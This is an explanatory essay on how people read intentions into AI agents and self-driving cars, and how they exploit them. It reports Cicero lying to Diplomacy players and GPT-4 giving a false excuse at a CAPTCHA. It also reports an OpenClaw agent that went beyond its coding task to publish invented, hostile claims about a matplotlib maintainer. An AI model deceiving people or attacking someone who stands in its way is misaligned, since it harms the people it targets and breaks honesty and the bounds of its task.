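People also infer that someone who cooperates with them has similar interests. Wang and colleagues note that when an agent's role is unclear, people can be unsure whose interests it serves, but they found no incidents involving agents that act for parties with conflicting interests. An older board game experiment gives some idea of what one might look like.

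In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private, then all reveal their moves at once, and they don't have to keep their promises. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), researchers at Meta described Cicero, an AI system that combined a language model with software for planning moves. Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

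The website told its users that it had taken part in AI research and that some types of game included AI players. But Cicero's opponents were not told that they were playing an AI in these particular games. Usernames were hidden during play, so players couldn't look up an opponent's record. No messages during the games indicated that anyone believed Cicero was an AI, though one player voiced a suspicion in a chat after a game. The researchers told all the players about the AI when the study ended.

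Players who took Cicero for a person formed alliances and coordinated attacks with it. A human ally may hesitate to betray someone who has helped them, or may worry about an angry reply. Cicero's messages sounded like a friendly teammate's, but it chose its moves by calculating what each player was likely to do next, and it could drop a plan when the calculation changed.

Meta's researchers tried to make Cicero largely honest, but Park and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI deception* that it still deceived people. In one game, Cicero was playing France and agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea, then promised to help England if anyone invaded there. Park and colleagues also recount that Cicero once went offline for ten minutes, and when another player asked where it had been, it answered, "I am on the phone with my gf."

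A player's absence from a game usually has a personal explanation, and Cicero gave a false one for its own absence. The other player had no reason to doubt the answer, which may have made Cicero seem more like someone with an ordinary life outside the game. GPT-4 similarly blamed poor eyesight for its trouble with a CAPTCHA.

The harm was small, because the players lost only games, and they expected lies in them. A strong human player would have beaten many of them and might have told the same lies. Some players might have done better if they had known they were playing a machine, by relying less on loyalty or joining forces against it. The experiment could not test this, because it included no games in which the opponents knew. The mistake would matter more in a negotiation over rent or wages, where people don't usually agree in advance that everyone may lie.

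### The "um" in a phone call

In May 2018, Google demonstrated a phone agent called Duplex by playing recordings of it booking a haircut and calling a restaurant. The voice said "um" and "mm-hmm", and the people who answered spoke to it as they would to a customer. Neither asked whether the caller was a machine, though the recordings don't show what they believed.

In *Google Duplex*, the Google engineers Leviathan and Matias (2018) introduced the system and explained that it said "hmm" and "uh" when it had to join dissimilar pieces of recorded speech or wait for its own processing. They described these sounds as a natural way to signal that the system was still working on its answer. Google also made Duplex answer a simple "hello?" almost at once, but sometimes pause longer than it needed to after a complicated sentence, because the conversation then felt more natural.

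The "um" was therefore partly truthful. It is normally a cue, but Google turned it into a signal. When the software needed time, the "um" correctly indicated a delay, but it also suggested that a person was on the line, thinking about the question. A pause longer than the software needed was less truthful, because it suggested effort where there was none.

Phoning a restaurant takes a person a few minutes, so staff may conclude that a caller probably wants the table. If software makes the calls, a customer could reserve tables at five restaurants and decide later. Staff would then be wrong to treat a polite, slightly hesitant caller as evidence of a serious booking. This harm is possible, but the demonstration provided no evidence that it had occurred.

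In the calls Google played, mistaking the machine for a person seems to have done little harm. The salon booked an appointment, as it would have for any caller. If the caller had said it was a machine, some staff might have hung up, and others might have spoken more slowly and clearly. Google's audience knew the caller was a machine, but critics objected that the people on the phone had not been told. Within days, Google said it would build the system to disclose that it was automated.

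In 2019, Chen and Metz reported in The New York Times that people in call centers made about a quarter of Duplex calls, and that a person stepped in during about 15% of those that software had started. Restaurant staff who had heard of the system could easily have made the opposite mistake and taken one of these human callers for a machine.

### Whose anger was it?

People who know they are dealing with a machine still have to decide what to infer from its behavior about the people behind it. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) describes such a case from the target's point of view. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a library of charting code that programmers download about 130 million times a month. The maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, had been receiving so many poor contributions written with AI that they required a human who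 understood the code to be involved in every new contribution.

On February 10, 2026, an account called MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to make some of matplotlib's code run faster. The account's website identified it as an AI agent running on OpenClaw, free software for running agents on one's own computer. Willison (2026) noted a suspicious row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji on the account's profile, which people associate with OpenClaw. Shambaugh closed the request because the task was meant for human contributors.

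The task was also meant for beginners. Shambaugh had found the possible improvement, measured it and written up the solution, which took longer than making the change himself. Maintainers do this to give new programmers something easy to learn on, and perhaps a reason to stay with the project. They can reasonably take a newcomer's effort as a sign of interest, as a restaurant might take a phone call, but their work is wasted on an agent that won't join the community. Here the maintainers didn't mistake the agent for a person, because it was open about being an agent.

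The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and hypocrisy. It had looked through his past contributions and searched the web for personal information, and it presented invented details as fact. It attributed his decision to "insecurity, plain and simple", and claimed that he feared AI would make him worthless. This is an example of the correspondence bias described earlier, because the project's rules were enough to explain the decision. A second post described the dispute as a "war". The agent later published an apology.

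If a person had written a post like this, readers would conclude that the writer was furious. Shambaugh had to consider several other explanations. The operator, who had set up the agent, might have ordered the attack, or might have given the agent a combative personality and then paid little attention to it. Or the agent might have become combative by itself, since OpenClaw stores an agent's personality in a text file that the agent can edit.

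The operator came forward anonymously six days after the post appeared and called the agent a "social experiment". In a statement that Shambaugh published, the operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went online. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work, and otherwise sent only short messages. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

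The operator also shared the personality file. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down when it was right, not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" it, and not to be an asshole. The operator could not say when the line about not standing down had appeared, so the agent may have added it. The file had no instruction to attack anyone, but a hostile reply to a rejection is unsurprising given the instructions it did have.

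Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without being told to, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that the agent was really a person pretending to be an AI. These are one man's estimates, but he published the evidence behind them.

Shambaugh found that the account was active day and night for 59 hours, and that the attack came 8 hours in. Nobody can type for 59 hours without sleeping, so this counts strongly against a person doing everything by hand. It is much weaker evidence about whether the operator ordered the attack, because the software would have kept running either way, and one short message would have been enough to give the order. The operator's denial doesn't settle this, since the operator was anonymous and had an obvious interest in seeming uninvolved.

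Whether the operator ordered the attack matters for deciding what to do. An operator who ordered it could order another, and would deserve blame for malice. If the operator was only careless, they would deserve blame for that instead, and closer supervision or a different personality file might have prevented the attack. Shambaugh argues that the answer matters less than people think, which is fair as a description of the danger, since either a person has found an easy and untraceable way to harass others or software has attacked someone who stood in its way.

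Shambaugh writes that he understood the post came from an AI, not from an obsessive human who might want to hurt him physically. Someone who had taken the agent for a person might have feared an attack and called the police or stopped contributing to the project.

The agent disclosed in its post that an AI agent had written the rejected code, but this did not protect the reputation of the man it criticized. His informal impression was that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its post and not to his account or the original discussion. Many of these readers must have known that the complaint came from an AI, and it persuaded them anyway. The damage came from false and one-sided claims, which could have done the same under a human name.

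Hiding the agent's identity would not have got the code accepted, because the maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile and too dependent on the particular machine to be worth making. If they had taken the agent for a beginner, they would probably have spent time helping it before rejecting the code.

The dispute also led to a case in which people did mistake a machine's words for a person's. The technology news site Ars Technica covered the story and attributed quotations to Shambaugh that he had never written. After he objected, the site withdrew the article and admitted that AI had produced the quotations. Wang and colleagues would class this as "unclear provenance", a problem they found in 224 of their 695 incidents, where people can't tell where information came from. The harm came entirely from the mistake, because the quotations would not have misled readers who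 knew that Shambaugh hadn't written them.

Wang and colleagues list the attack on Shambaugh under a different heading, "boundary violation", because the agent went beyond its task of contributing code. By this classification, the problem was how much the agent was free to do, which its apology did not change. The hostile post stayed online after the apology, and the agent kept proposing changes to other projects. The operator said that their only reply to the agent's reports of criticism was "you should act more professional". The agent's account on GitHub, where the dispute took place, became inactive only after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down.

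## How do people act once they know an agent is automated?

The matplotlib maintainers closed MJ Rathbun's request because they knew it came from an AI agent. Knowing that an agent is automated can change how people act toward it as well as what they believe about it. Researchers have found that some drivers who recognize a self-driving car keep well away from it, some treat it like any other car, and some pull out in front of it because they expect it to brake.

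### Crossing in front of an empty driver's seat

In 2015, California still required self-driving test cars to have a person in the driver's seat, so pedestrians there had little chance of meeting an empty one. In *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) got around this by hiding the driver in a costume shaped like a car seat. He looked out through black fabric and steered with the lower part of the wheel. The car had a sensor on its roof and stickers that read "Stanford Autonomous Car". A coordinator radioed the driver when people were approaching, so that the car would reach the crosswalk just as they were about to step out.

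Cameras recorded 67 people on the Stanford campus, 49 at the exit of a parking lot and 18 at a traffic circle busy with cyclists. Of the 30 people the researchers interviewed afterwards, 26 believed the car was driving itself, and 24 had noticed that nobody seemed to be in the driver's seat.

Nearly all of the 67 pedestrians crossed normally, and only two clearly avoided the front of the car by walking around it. Both did so on a day when the driver deliberately approached faster, stopped later, and briefly moved again after a full stop. Some other pedestrians hesitated. One described waiting to see what the car would do, starting to cross, and stopping when the car began to move, much like the family at the curb in Brown's footage.

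Believing the car was automated also seems to have made people more forgiving. Only one person appeared upset when the car crept forward. That person said a human driver would have provoked "a really negative reaction", but an autonomous car was an interesting idea. Rothenbücher and colleagues had the impression that people made allowances for a machine that was still learning. People may become less patient once such cars are common and they expect the cars to drive competently.

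The study had no ordinary car for comparison, so the finding that people crossed normally is the researchers' judgment of the paths people took. Pedestrians also had little to exploit, because they had the right of way at the parking lot exit and could expect any driver to stop.

### Do drivers pull out sooner in front of automated cars?

Drivers waiting to join or cross a busy road have more to gain from a cautious car, because they have to choose a gap in the traffic. Researchers call the shortest gap a driver would accept the critical gap. If drivers expect automated cars to brake for them, their critical gap in front of those cars should be shorter.

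*Driver responses to encountering automated vehicles in an urban environment* (2017), from the British transport research company TRL, describes a simulator test with 60 drivers. The drivers read that self-driving cars avoid risks and obey traffic laws. They then crossed a road on which the gaps between cars gradually grew from 0.5 to 6.5 seconds. Automated cars made up either 20% or 80% of the traffic. All the cars behaved identically, and only a roof sensor identified the automated ones.

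The drivers pulled out in front of automated cars roughly in proportion to those cars' share of the traffic. They did so in 18% of crossings when automated cars made up 20% of the traffic, and in 82% when they made up 80%. Drivers accepted slightly shorter gaps when automated cars were common (4.42 seconds on average, compared with 4.62), but the gap did not depend on whether the car they pulled out in front of was automated or on how conspicuous the sensors were.

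The result for conspicuousness is limited evidence about labels, because the trial had no condition in which the automated cars looked like the others. TRL compared a sensor on a rack with one mounted directly on the roof, and most drivers found the automated cars easy to identify, so both designs served as visible labels.

Another task in the same trial gives weak evidence that some drivers may exploit automated cars. Drivers stuck behind a slow car could either pull into a gap between two faster vehicles or wait for both to pass. They pulled in on 9 of 120 drives when the vehicle behind the gap had a human driver, 15 of 120 when it was automated with the less conspicuous sensor, and 21 of 120 when it was automated with the more conspicuous one. TRL considered these numbers too small for a reliable statistical test, and some of the cases came from a few drivers who pulled in on at least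 four of their six drives.

In a field test in the Netherlands, drivers accepted shorter gaps in front of a car they thought was automated (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022, *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*). Eighteen men drove their own cars on a quiet road shared with a Toyota Prius, which the same professional drove every time. On some runs he kept his hands visible at the top of the steering wheel. On others he held the bottom of the wheel, and the car had a fake laser sensor on its roof and a "Self-driving" sticker on its side.

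As the Prius approached at 40 km/h, each participant lowered a hand to show the last moment he would have pulled out. They indicated significantly shorter gaps when the Prius looked automated. They also moved back into the lane closer in front of it after overtaking. On average, they did not follow it any more closely. About half kept further back from the "automated" car than from the ordinary one, and the other half followed it more closely.

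Partway through, some participants read that the self-driving car detected everything around it and drove very safely, and the others read that it sometimes failed to detect things. Among those who read the favorable description, the average critical gap fell from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds, which at 40 km/h means letting the car come about 14 meters closer. The unfavorable description made no significant difference.

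This is evidence that trust affects how close people are willing to get, but lowering a hand is much less risky than pulling out. The researchers had shown participants pictures of the car with and without its sensor and sticker, so some could have guessed what the test was about. Only eight or nine participants read each version of the description, and the two groups' critical gaps already differed by about two seconds before they read anything.

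### When a label reverses the effect of driving style

In *Gap Acceptance Behavior at Priority Intersections*, Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2022) varied both how automated cars looked and how they drove. In a simulator, 95 drivers joined a main road on which half the traffic was automated. The automated cars were recognizable in some drives and looked like the other cars in others. One group of drivers met defensive automated cars, another met aggressive ones, and a third met a mixture. The driving styles differed in speed and in how closely the cars followed other vehicles.

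On average, recognizing the automated cars made little difference. The critical gap was 6.44 seconds when the cars looked ordinary and 6.59 seconds when they were recognizable. *It's just another car driving* (Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues, 2025) cites the study as finding that recognizability had no effect, whatever the driving style, but the study's results for each style show effects in opposite directions.

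| How the automated cars drove | Critical gap when they looked ordinary | Critical gap in front of a recognizable automated car |
|---|---|---|
| Defensively | 6.53 s | 6.15 s |
| Aggressively | 6.31 s | 6.86 s |
| Some of each | 6.48 s | 6.32 s |

When drivers could not tell which cars were automated, they accepted shorter gaps in aggressive traffic (6.15 seconds) than in defensive traffic (6.86 seconds). When they could tell, they left more room in front of aggressive automated cars (6.53 seconds) than in front of defensive ones (6.31 seconds). The first difference was clearly statistically significant, but the second was only barely so.

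Different people met the defensive and the aggressive automated cars. When the automated cars were recognizable, the two groups had almost identical critical gaps for pulling out in front of a human driver (6.66 and 6.69 seconds). This suggests that they were reacting to the automated cars in particular, rather than one group being more careful in general.

A label can therefore help drivers learn how one kind of car behaves and adjust to it, rather than respond only to the traffic as a whole. Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah conclude in the journal version of the study, *How do the recognizability and driving styles of automated vehicles*, that recognizability and driving style act together. On this evidence, Waymo's change to a more assertive style could make drivers who recognize its cars more careful around them.

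### What people say they do

Most participants in these experiments had little or no experience of driverless cars. Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed 52 people in US cities where such cars already operate, most of whom encountered the cars at least once a week. The table shows how many interviewees described each response. One person could describe several.

| Response to driverless cars | People |
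|---|---|
| Was more cautious or hesitant | 19 |
| Waited and let the car pass | 17 |
| Slowed down to keep more distance | 15 |
| Criticized, avoided, protested against or attacked the cars | 14 |
| Sped up to overtake | 10 |
| Took advantage of the car | 10 |

The cautious participants mostly doubted that a car would notice them. One said they would probably wait for an automated vehicle to go rather than cross in front of it. Another felt a car might not spot them in a crosswalk or on the sidewalk. Other people may let a machine pass because it is easier. *Walking with Robots* (2026), a study of robots in transit spaces, notes that researchers have repeatedly seen people clear space for robots and adapt to their movements.

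Those who took advantage of the cars did so for different reasons. One said, "It is very easy to cut them off. They will stop," and described confidently merging in front of a "robot car", which gained them time or a place in the lane. Another enjoyed stepping off the curb at the last second to make a car stop. A third rode a bicycle very slowly in front of cars operated by the company Cruise to see what they would do, until one stopped completely. People may tire of such games once the cars are no longer new, but a driver in a hurry will still have a reason to cut in.

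The interviews show that real road users exploit driverless cars, which experiments with staged cars and simulators can only suggest. But the interviews can't show how common any of this behavior is. The researchers counted what people happened to mention, and someone who cuts off cars may not have admitted it. Seven participants came from an online forum about self-driving cars, two more came through those seven, and a recruitment agency found the rest.

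### Why do the results differ?

Opposite responses can cancel out in an average. If half of all drivers pulled out half a second sooner in front of an automated car and the other half waited half a second longer, the average would not change. The participants in the Dutch test who followed the "automated" Prius split in roughly this way.

Trust could explain much of the division. Soni and colleagues describe an earlier field test in China in which ten drivers followed an automated car. Those who believed in the technology followed it more closely than they followed a human driver, skeptics kept further back, and neutral drivers made no distinction. In two other small tests, each with nine American drivers, people followed automated cars somewhat more closely. Nordhoff and colleagues found that 19 participants expressed trust in the cars' abilities and 19 expressed distrust, which could help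 explain why some let the cars pass while others cut them off.

The effect also depends on where the driver is relative to the automated car. A driver who pulls out in front of one relies on it to brake, so trusting it makes a shorter gap seem safe. A driver following one has to do the braking, and that car's quick reactions don't help and may even make it stop more suddenly. Reddy (2025), in *Human Driving Behavior when Interacting with Automated Vehicles*, a doctoral thesis that combines several of these experiments, finds that drivers change their behavior more in front of automated cars than elsewhere. One exception is a simulator experiment in which drivers also stopped closer behind cars that looked automated.

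Experience may matter as much as trust. TRL suggested that its participants treated automated cars like any others because they knew too little about them to do anything else. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) describes experiments in which people repeatedly met a simulated automated car programmed to influence them, for instance to make them yield. This worked at first, but online participants learned to ignore the car's moves, and 30 people in a driving simulator learned to anticipate and avoid them. The participants had practiced driving until they reached expert scores, so they were probably learning about the car and not just becoming better drivers.

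Most field tests and simulator trials last an hour or two, which may be too short for people to discover what they can get away with. The people Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed had much longer to find out. But experience could also make people more careful if they learn that the cars have become more aggressive or behave unpredictably.

These adjustments are small for each driver, but they can add up. Reddy's thesis simulates traffic where a side road joins a main road. When three quarters of the vehicles were automated, ignoring how human drivers adapt to them could lead to underestimating delays on the side road by about 75%.

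### Crossing the street as a game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two players head toward each other and each wants the other to give way. If neither does, both suffer. Adam Millard-Ball, of the University of California, Santa Cruz, applied this to pedestrians and drivers at crosswalks without traffic signals. According to the university's *Driving change*, the pedestrian in the model gives way to a conventional car but goes first when the car is self-driving, because the pedestrian knows that it will not be drunk or distracted and will follow the law.

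Suppose, as an illustration, that a pedestrian gains 1 point by crossing first, gets 0 by waiting and loses 50 if the car hits them. Let p be the probability that the car yields, and assume for now that a car that doesn't yield always hits the pedestrian. Crossing is then worthwhile on average if:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 50 > 0

Suppose a pedestrian gains 1 point by crossing if a car yields and loses 50 points if it hits them. The pedestrian should cross if the chance that the car yields is greater than 50 ÷ 51, or about 98%. A pedestrian who believes the chance is 95% expects to lose 1.55 points by stepping out, and should wait. If a label raises that belief to 99%, the pedestrian expects to gain 0.49 points and should cross. The increase of four percentage points changes the decision because it cuts the pedestrian's estimate of the collision risk from 5% to 1%.

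Pedestrians can exploit a car's caution only if they know which cars are cautious. The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* reports that Millard-Ball makes the same point and expects people to keep waiting while they can't tell automated cars from human drivers. Suppose human drivers yield 95% of the time and automated cars 99%. If half the cars are automated and all look alike, the average is 97% and the pedestrian waits for every car. Stepping out in front of an unknown car would be worth it only if automated cars made up more than about three quarters of the traffic. If automated cars were labeled, pedestrians could step out in front of them from the start.

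In real traffic, pedestrians often escape a car that fails to yield by jumping back. If they escaped unharmed nine times out of ten, the expected loss from a car that didn't yield would be 5 points instead of 50. The threshold would fall to 5 ÷ 6, or about 83%, and people would step out in front of most human drivers as well. A label that raised their belief that a car would yield from 95% to 99% would then have no effect on their behavior. A label affects only people whose belief is close to their own threshold.

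A label can also have the opposite effect. The participant who feared that driverless cars would not spot them presumably thinks an automated car is less likely to yield than a human driver. Someone who thinks this will wait longer when they see a label.

Rothenbücher and colleagues cite research showing that drivers keep up their speed to tell pedestrians that they won't give way. Pedestrians take this seriously because the driver may be aggressive or may not have seen them. Self-driving cars mostly lack this tactic, because a fast approach won't deter pedestrians if everyone knows that a company's cars will always stop.

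According to UC Santa Cruz, Millard-Ball thinks this disadvantage could slow self-driving cars so much in cities that fewer people would want them. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), he imagines downtown Phoenix and Manhattan gridlocked in 2050. He also sees a possible benefit, since neighborhoods might be redesigned around people on foot.

So far, the evidence supports the model's reasoning more than its forecast. Some interviewees reason as the model predicts, but more said they wait. A car can also lose its turn without anyone trying to exploit it. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), a robotaxi user observes that another vehicle may cut in while the robotaxi hesitates, and then the robotaxi can't move forward at all. The other driver may simply see an opening, as they would in front of a hesitant human driver.

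### Do people cooperate less with a known machine?

In the crossing game, a label changes only what people expect a machine to do. In reality, it could also change how they feel about taking advantage of the machine. Economists study this with games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. Each earns more by refusing, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both refuse.

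Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, had people play this game repeatedly with either a person or a bot. The researchers told some participants the truth about their partner and lied to others. Bots that participants believed to be human won more cooperation than real people did. This advantage disappeared when participants knew they were playing a bot, and they remained biased against it even after many rounds in which it had been willing to cooperate. Because the researchers varied what participants were told independently of who was really playing, they could separate the effect of believing a partner was a bot from the effect of how the partner played.

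Disclosure had a larger negative effect in *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo and colleagues, 2019), a field experiment that randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to sales calls from chatbots or human staff. Undisclosed chatbots sold as much as proficient employees and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed at the start of the call that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by about 80%. Customers who knew were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although the software was the same. The drop was smaller when the disclosure came later in the call or the customer had used chatbots before.

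These calls took place before the current generation of chatbots, and far more people are now used to talking to one, so the 80% figure may overstate what disclosure would cost a company today. A lost sale hurts the seller, but not necessarily a customer who decides they don't want the product.

People may expect a machine to cooperate and still treat it worse than they would treat a person. In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Karpus and colleagues report nine experiments with several games, including the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. Participants were less willing to return an AI partner's cooperation than a human's, and they exploited the AI more. Distrust can't explain the difference, because they expected both kinds of partner to be equally cooperative.

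In the crossing game, this would mean a label changes the payoffs as well as the probability. Someone who feels bad about forcing a human driver to brake gains less than 1 point from crossing first, but may not feel bad about doing the same to an empty car. A human driver can also get angry. Ten of the people Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed described less frustration or anger around driverless cars because the cars don't react to emotional behavior such as honking. This may calm some drivers, but it also means nobody honks at them when they cut in.

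This willingness to exploit machines may depend partly on culture. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), Karpus and colleagues compared participants in the United States and Japan. The Americans cooperated less with artificial agents than with people, as in the earlier experiments, while the Japanese participants cooperated with both about equally. One reason may be that people in Japan feel more guilt when they exploit a machine. Results from American cities, including the interviews about driverless cars, may therefore not apply everywhere.

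### Do people still see motives in a known machine?

People who exploit a machine because it will brake or can't be hurt are treating it as a device, but they may also suspect it of wanting something. In *Too good to be true*, Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck (2024) tested this by having a young man or a small humanoid robot offer people a cookie. Both said the cookies were left over from eating with friends. In half the cases, the offer also included two dollars for anyone who would eat one.

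Earlier research had found that the money puts people off when the offer comes from a person, because they imagine a hidden catch, although economists would normally expect it to make the offer more attractive. Lebrun and colleagues showed 466 Americans a picture of the man or the robot online and asked what they would do. They also made the offer in person to 224 people at a New Zealand university, where a hidden experimenter controlled the robot. The table gives the share who accepted the cookie.

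| Who made the offer | Cookie alone | Cookie and $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Man, in a picture | 26% | 12% |
| Robot, in a picture | 53% | 40% |
| Man, in person | 65% | 24% |
| Robot, in person | 61% | 30% |

The money made people less likely to accept in all four cases. In person, people could see that the robot was a robot, and only 58 centimeters tall, but the money still halved acceptance of its offer. There was no significant difference between the robot and the man. When people explained their decisions, 28 of the 60 who had met the robot with the money mentioned some suspicion, as did 22 of the 54 who had met the man with the money.

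Online participants were more willing to accept the robot's offer than the man's, but this may have little to do with trusting robots. More than half of those who saw the man's picture cited the rule about not taking food from strangers, compared with about a sixth of those who saw the robot's. Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the man or the robot had hidden reasons. They suspected the robot less, but adding the money made them more suspicious of both, raising the average rating from 3.3 to 5.1 for the man and from 2.8 to 4.0 for the robot.

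It isn't clear whose motives participants suspected. Someone who fears that a robot's cookie is poisoned may think that the robot has bad intentions or, more sensibly, that whoever put the cookie there does. Shambaugh faced the same question about the agent that attacked him and the person who ran it. The statement about hidden reasons referred to the robot, which may have led participants to answer as if it had its own reasons. Of the passersby who noticed the robot, 388 walked on, compared with 17 for the man, so those who stopped for the robot may have been unusually ready to treat it as a social partner.

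People also read intentions into a robot's mistakes. Rudaz and Licoppe's *Playing the Robot's Advocate* (2025) examined 200 recorded encounters between Pepper, a talking humanoid robot, and visitors to a Paris science museum. In one, a visitor asked Pepper for a joke, and it kept dancing in silence. His companions explained that it had not finished its dance and that he was disturbing it. Pepper then told him he could stop it by saying "stop dancing". When he did, it answered that it couldn't, because it was not dancing. Everyone laughed, and one companion said the robot was trolling him.

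The simplest explanation is that the software did not keep track of what the robot's body was doing. The companions treated this failure as a joke the robot was playing on their friend, which would require it to know what he expected and to frustrate him on purpose. The companions may have been joking themselves. Rudaz and Licoppe analyze what people said and did without claiming to know what they believed.

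But such a description can affect behavior whether or not anyone believes it. In another encounter, Pepper explained to a family how it got its name, and the child laughed. The robot said "excuse me?", as it is programmed to do whenever it detects sound but recognizes no words. The child protested that she had not said anything. The adults took the robot's question as a reproach and told her that it had introduced itself and she had not. She turned back to the robot and told it her name.

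## How are self-driving vehicles marked, and what have the marks done?

A mark on a self-driving car can show the car's status (whether it is driving itself) or its intention (such as stopping for someone who wants to cross). A United Nations road safety forum recommends that highly automated vehicles give other road users "sufficient information about their status and intention", according to *Turquoise lamps on cars that cannot drive themselves* by the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith.

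The family at the curb in Brown's footage could have used both a status mark and an intention display. A status mark would have shown them that software was driving, which might have made them more careful, but not whether the car would stay stopped. An intention display could have shown them that, but only if the software was already set to wait for them.

### Do displays of intention help pedestrians?

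Designers have tried words, symbols, moving strips of light and a smile on the front of the car, with mixed results in experiments. In *External Human-Machine Interfaces on Automated Vehicles*, de Clercq and colleagues (2019) showed 28 people approaching cars in virtual reality and asked them to indicate when they felt safe to cross. When a car was yielding, people were more likely to feel safe if it had a display, and they found text the least ambiguous. Clamann, Aubert and Cummings (2017) found less benefit when they put displays on a real vehicle. Pedestrians still relied mostly on older habits, such as judging how far away the vehicle was.

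A display can also do harm if people stop checking it against the car's movement. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, Kaleefathullah and colleagues put people in a pedestrian simulator with cars whose display reliably came on only when they were stopping. When the display later came on in a car that did not stop, some participants stepped into the road.

A display that reads "walk" also tells pedestrians to cross when the car can't ensure that traffic in the next lane will stop. Two people waiting on opposite sides of the street may both think the message is for them.

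Many people expect pedestrians to want the nod or wave they get from a human driver. In *Driverless Futures?* (2022), Tennant, Stares and colleagues asked some of their British respondents about zebra crossings, which are crosswalks without traffic lights. Of these respondents, 51% thought pedestrians would want to communicate with a self-driving vehicle just as they do with a driver, and 22% thought pedestrians would not mind being unable to. A larger share, 70%, thought the vehicle would need to understand the intentions of people at the roadside. A display can't help with that because it only sends information.

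### Why turquoise?

Regulators have concentrated on the simpler task of showing whether a vehicle is driving itself. The usual proposal is a marker lamp, an exterior light that comes on when it is. Nevada officials debated such a light as early as 2011, while drafting rules for automated driving. Smith recalls that Bruce Breslow, then director of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, called it the "Bresbulb".

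SAE, a standards organization for vehicle engineers, later recommended turquoise marker lamps in J3134, a voluntary recommended practice that doesn't override any country's lighting law. SAE also publishes the most widely used scale of automation. Level 2 is driver assistance. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the car alerts them. Levels 4 and 5 need no human driver, although Level 4 works only in certain places or conditions.

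Turquoise was available because vehicles and traffic signals were not already using it. Claims Journal's *Green-Blue Lights on the Road Could Soon Mean a Driverless Car* (2026) points out that US passenger cars have had red brake lights, amber turn signals and white headlamps for decades. Mercedes-Benz said it chose turquoise for its cars because other road users can detect it quickly and are unlikely to confuse it with traffic lights or emergency lighting. The company also said that numerous studies had found turquoise the best color for the purpose, but its announcement doesn't name the studies or give any figures.

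Mercedes-Benz was the first carmaker permitted to use such lamps in the United States. California gave it a two-year permit for test cars on freeways. Nevada allowed the lamps on production cars, starting with 2026 models of the EQS and S-Class, until the state changed its law. The cars used Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system. The California test cars had the lamps in their front and rear lights and side mirrors.

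The company expected the lamps to help police in particular. An officer who saw a lit lamp would know that a driver watching a film was allowed to look away from the road. The driver still would not be allowed to sleep, because a Level 3 driver has to be ready to take over.

Mercedes-Benz also expected to learn from the permits how automated vehicles and other road users interact. Potter's *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* reports that the tests ran from 2023 to 2025. Few bystanders can have learned what the lamps meant in that time, since the company had only a limited number of cars on the road.

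### Who wants self-driving cars labeled?

Most people want to be able to recognize a self-driving vehicle. Tennant and colleagues surveyed 4,860 people in Britain in late 2021 and 1,890 in the United States in early 2022. In Britain, 86% agreed with the statement "It must be clear to other road users if a vehicle is driving itself", as did 78% in the United States.

The British respondents came from commercial online panels. The researchers set quotas for age and sex and weighted the answers, but they warn against simply generalizing to the whole population. Even so, any error is unlikely to be large enough to overturn the 86% majority.

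The statement's wording is a bigger limitation. It doesn't mention a lamp or any drawback to having one, and someone who agreed with it might have thought that a company name and a roof full of sensors were clear enough. Few respondents could have met a driverless car by 2021, so they were mostly imagining the encounter. In the British sample, 86% also agreed that self-driving vehicles must follow the same rules as other road users. Tennant and colleagues note that people seem to want the vehicles to blend in while being identifiable as different.

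Specialists were much less keen on labels. Tennant and colleagues put a shorter version of the survey to 80 people they loosely call experts, and only 46% agreed with the same statement. The researchers invited 48 of them directly and found the other 32 through online forums. Almost 90% were men, and 37 were involved in developing the technology. As a group, they were about as enthusiastic about technology as the most optimistic tenth of men in the public samples.

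The gap between experts and the public is probably real, but its size is uncertain. A random sample of 80 could miss the true figure by about 11 percentage points either way, and this sample was not random. The British report also gives 61%, in one place, as the share of experts who rejected making it clear when a vehicle is driving itself, which can't be true if 46% agreed with it.

The survey didn't ask the experts why they disagreed, so we can only infer their reasons from their other answers. They were more confident than the public that self-driving vehicles could share the road without other people changing their behavior much. Only 36% of the experts thought the vehicles should stick to the formal rules in all situations, compared with 80% of the British public. Someone who expects a self-driving car to drive like any other car has less reason to want a label on it.

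The experts may also have feared that people would exploit labeled cars. Clear majorities expected other road users to cause problems for self-driving vehicles programmed to drive cautiously. Tennant and colleagues suggest that this worry explains why fewer experts than members of the public wanted the vehicles to drive more cautiously than human drivers do. The worry would also be a reason to oppose labels.

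### Why did China stop the blue lights?

Lights of this kind became common only in China, where they marked cars that people were still supposed to supervise. Sixth Tone's *Out of the Blue* (2026) reports that the Chinese carmaker Li Auto introduced them in 2022 to show other road users that its driver assistance system was in use. Other carmakers copied the idea, usually putting the blue lights on the side mirrors or low on the front and rear fenders.

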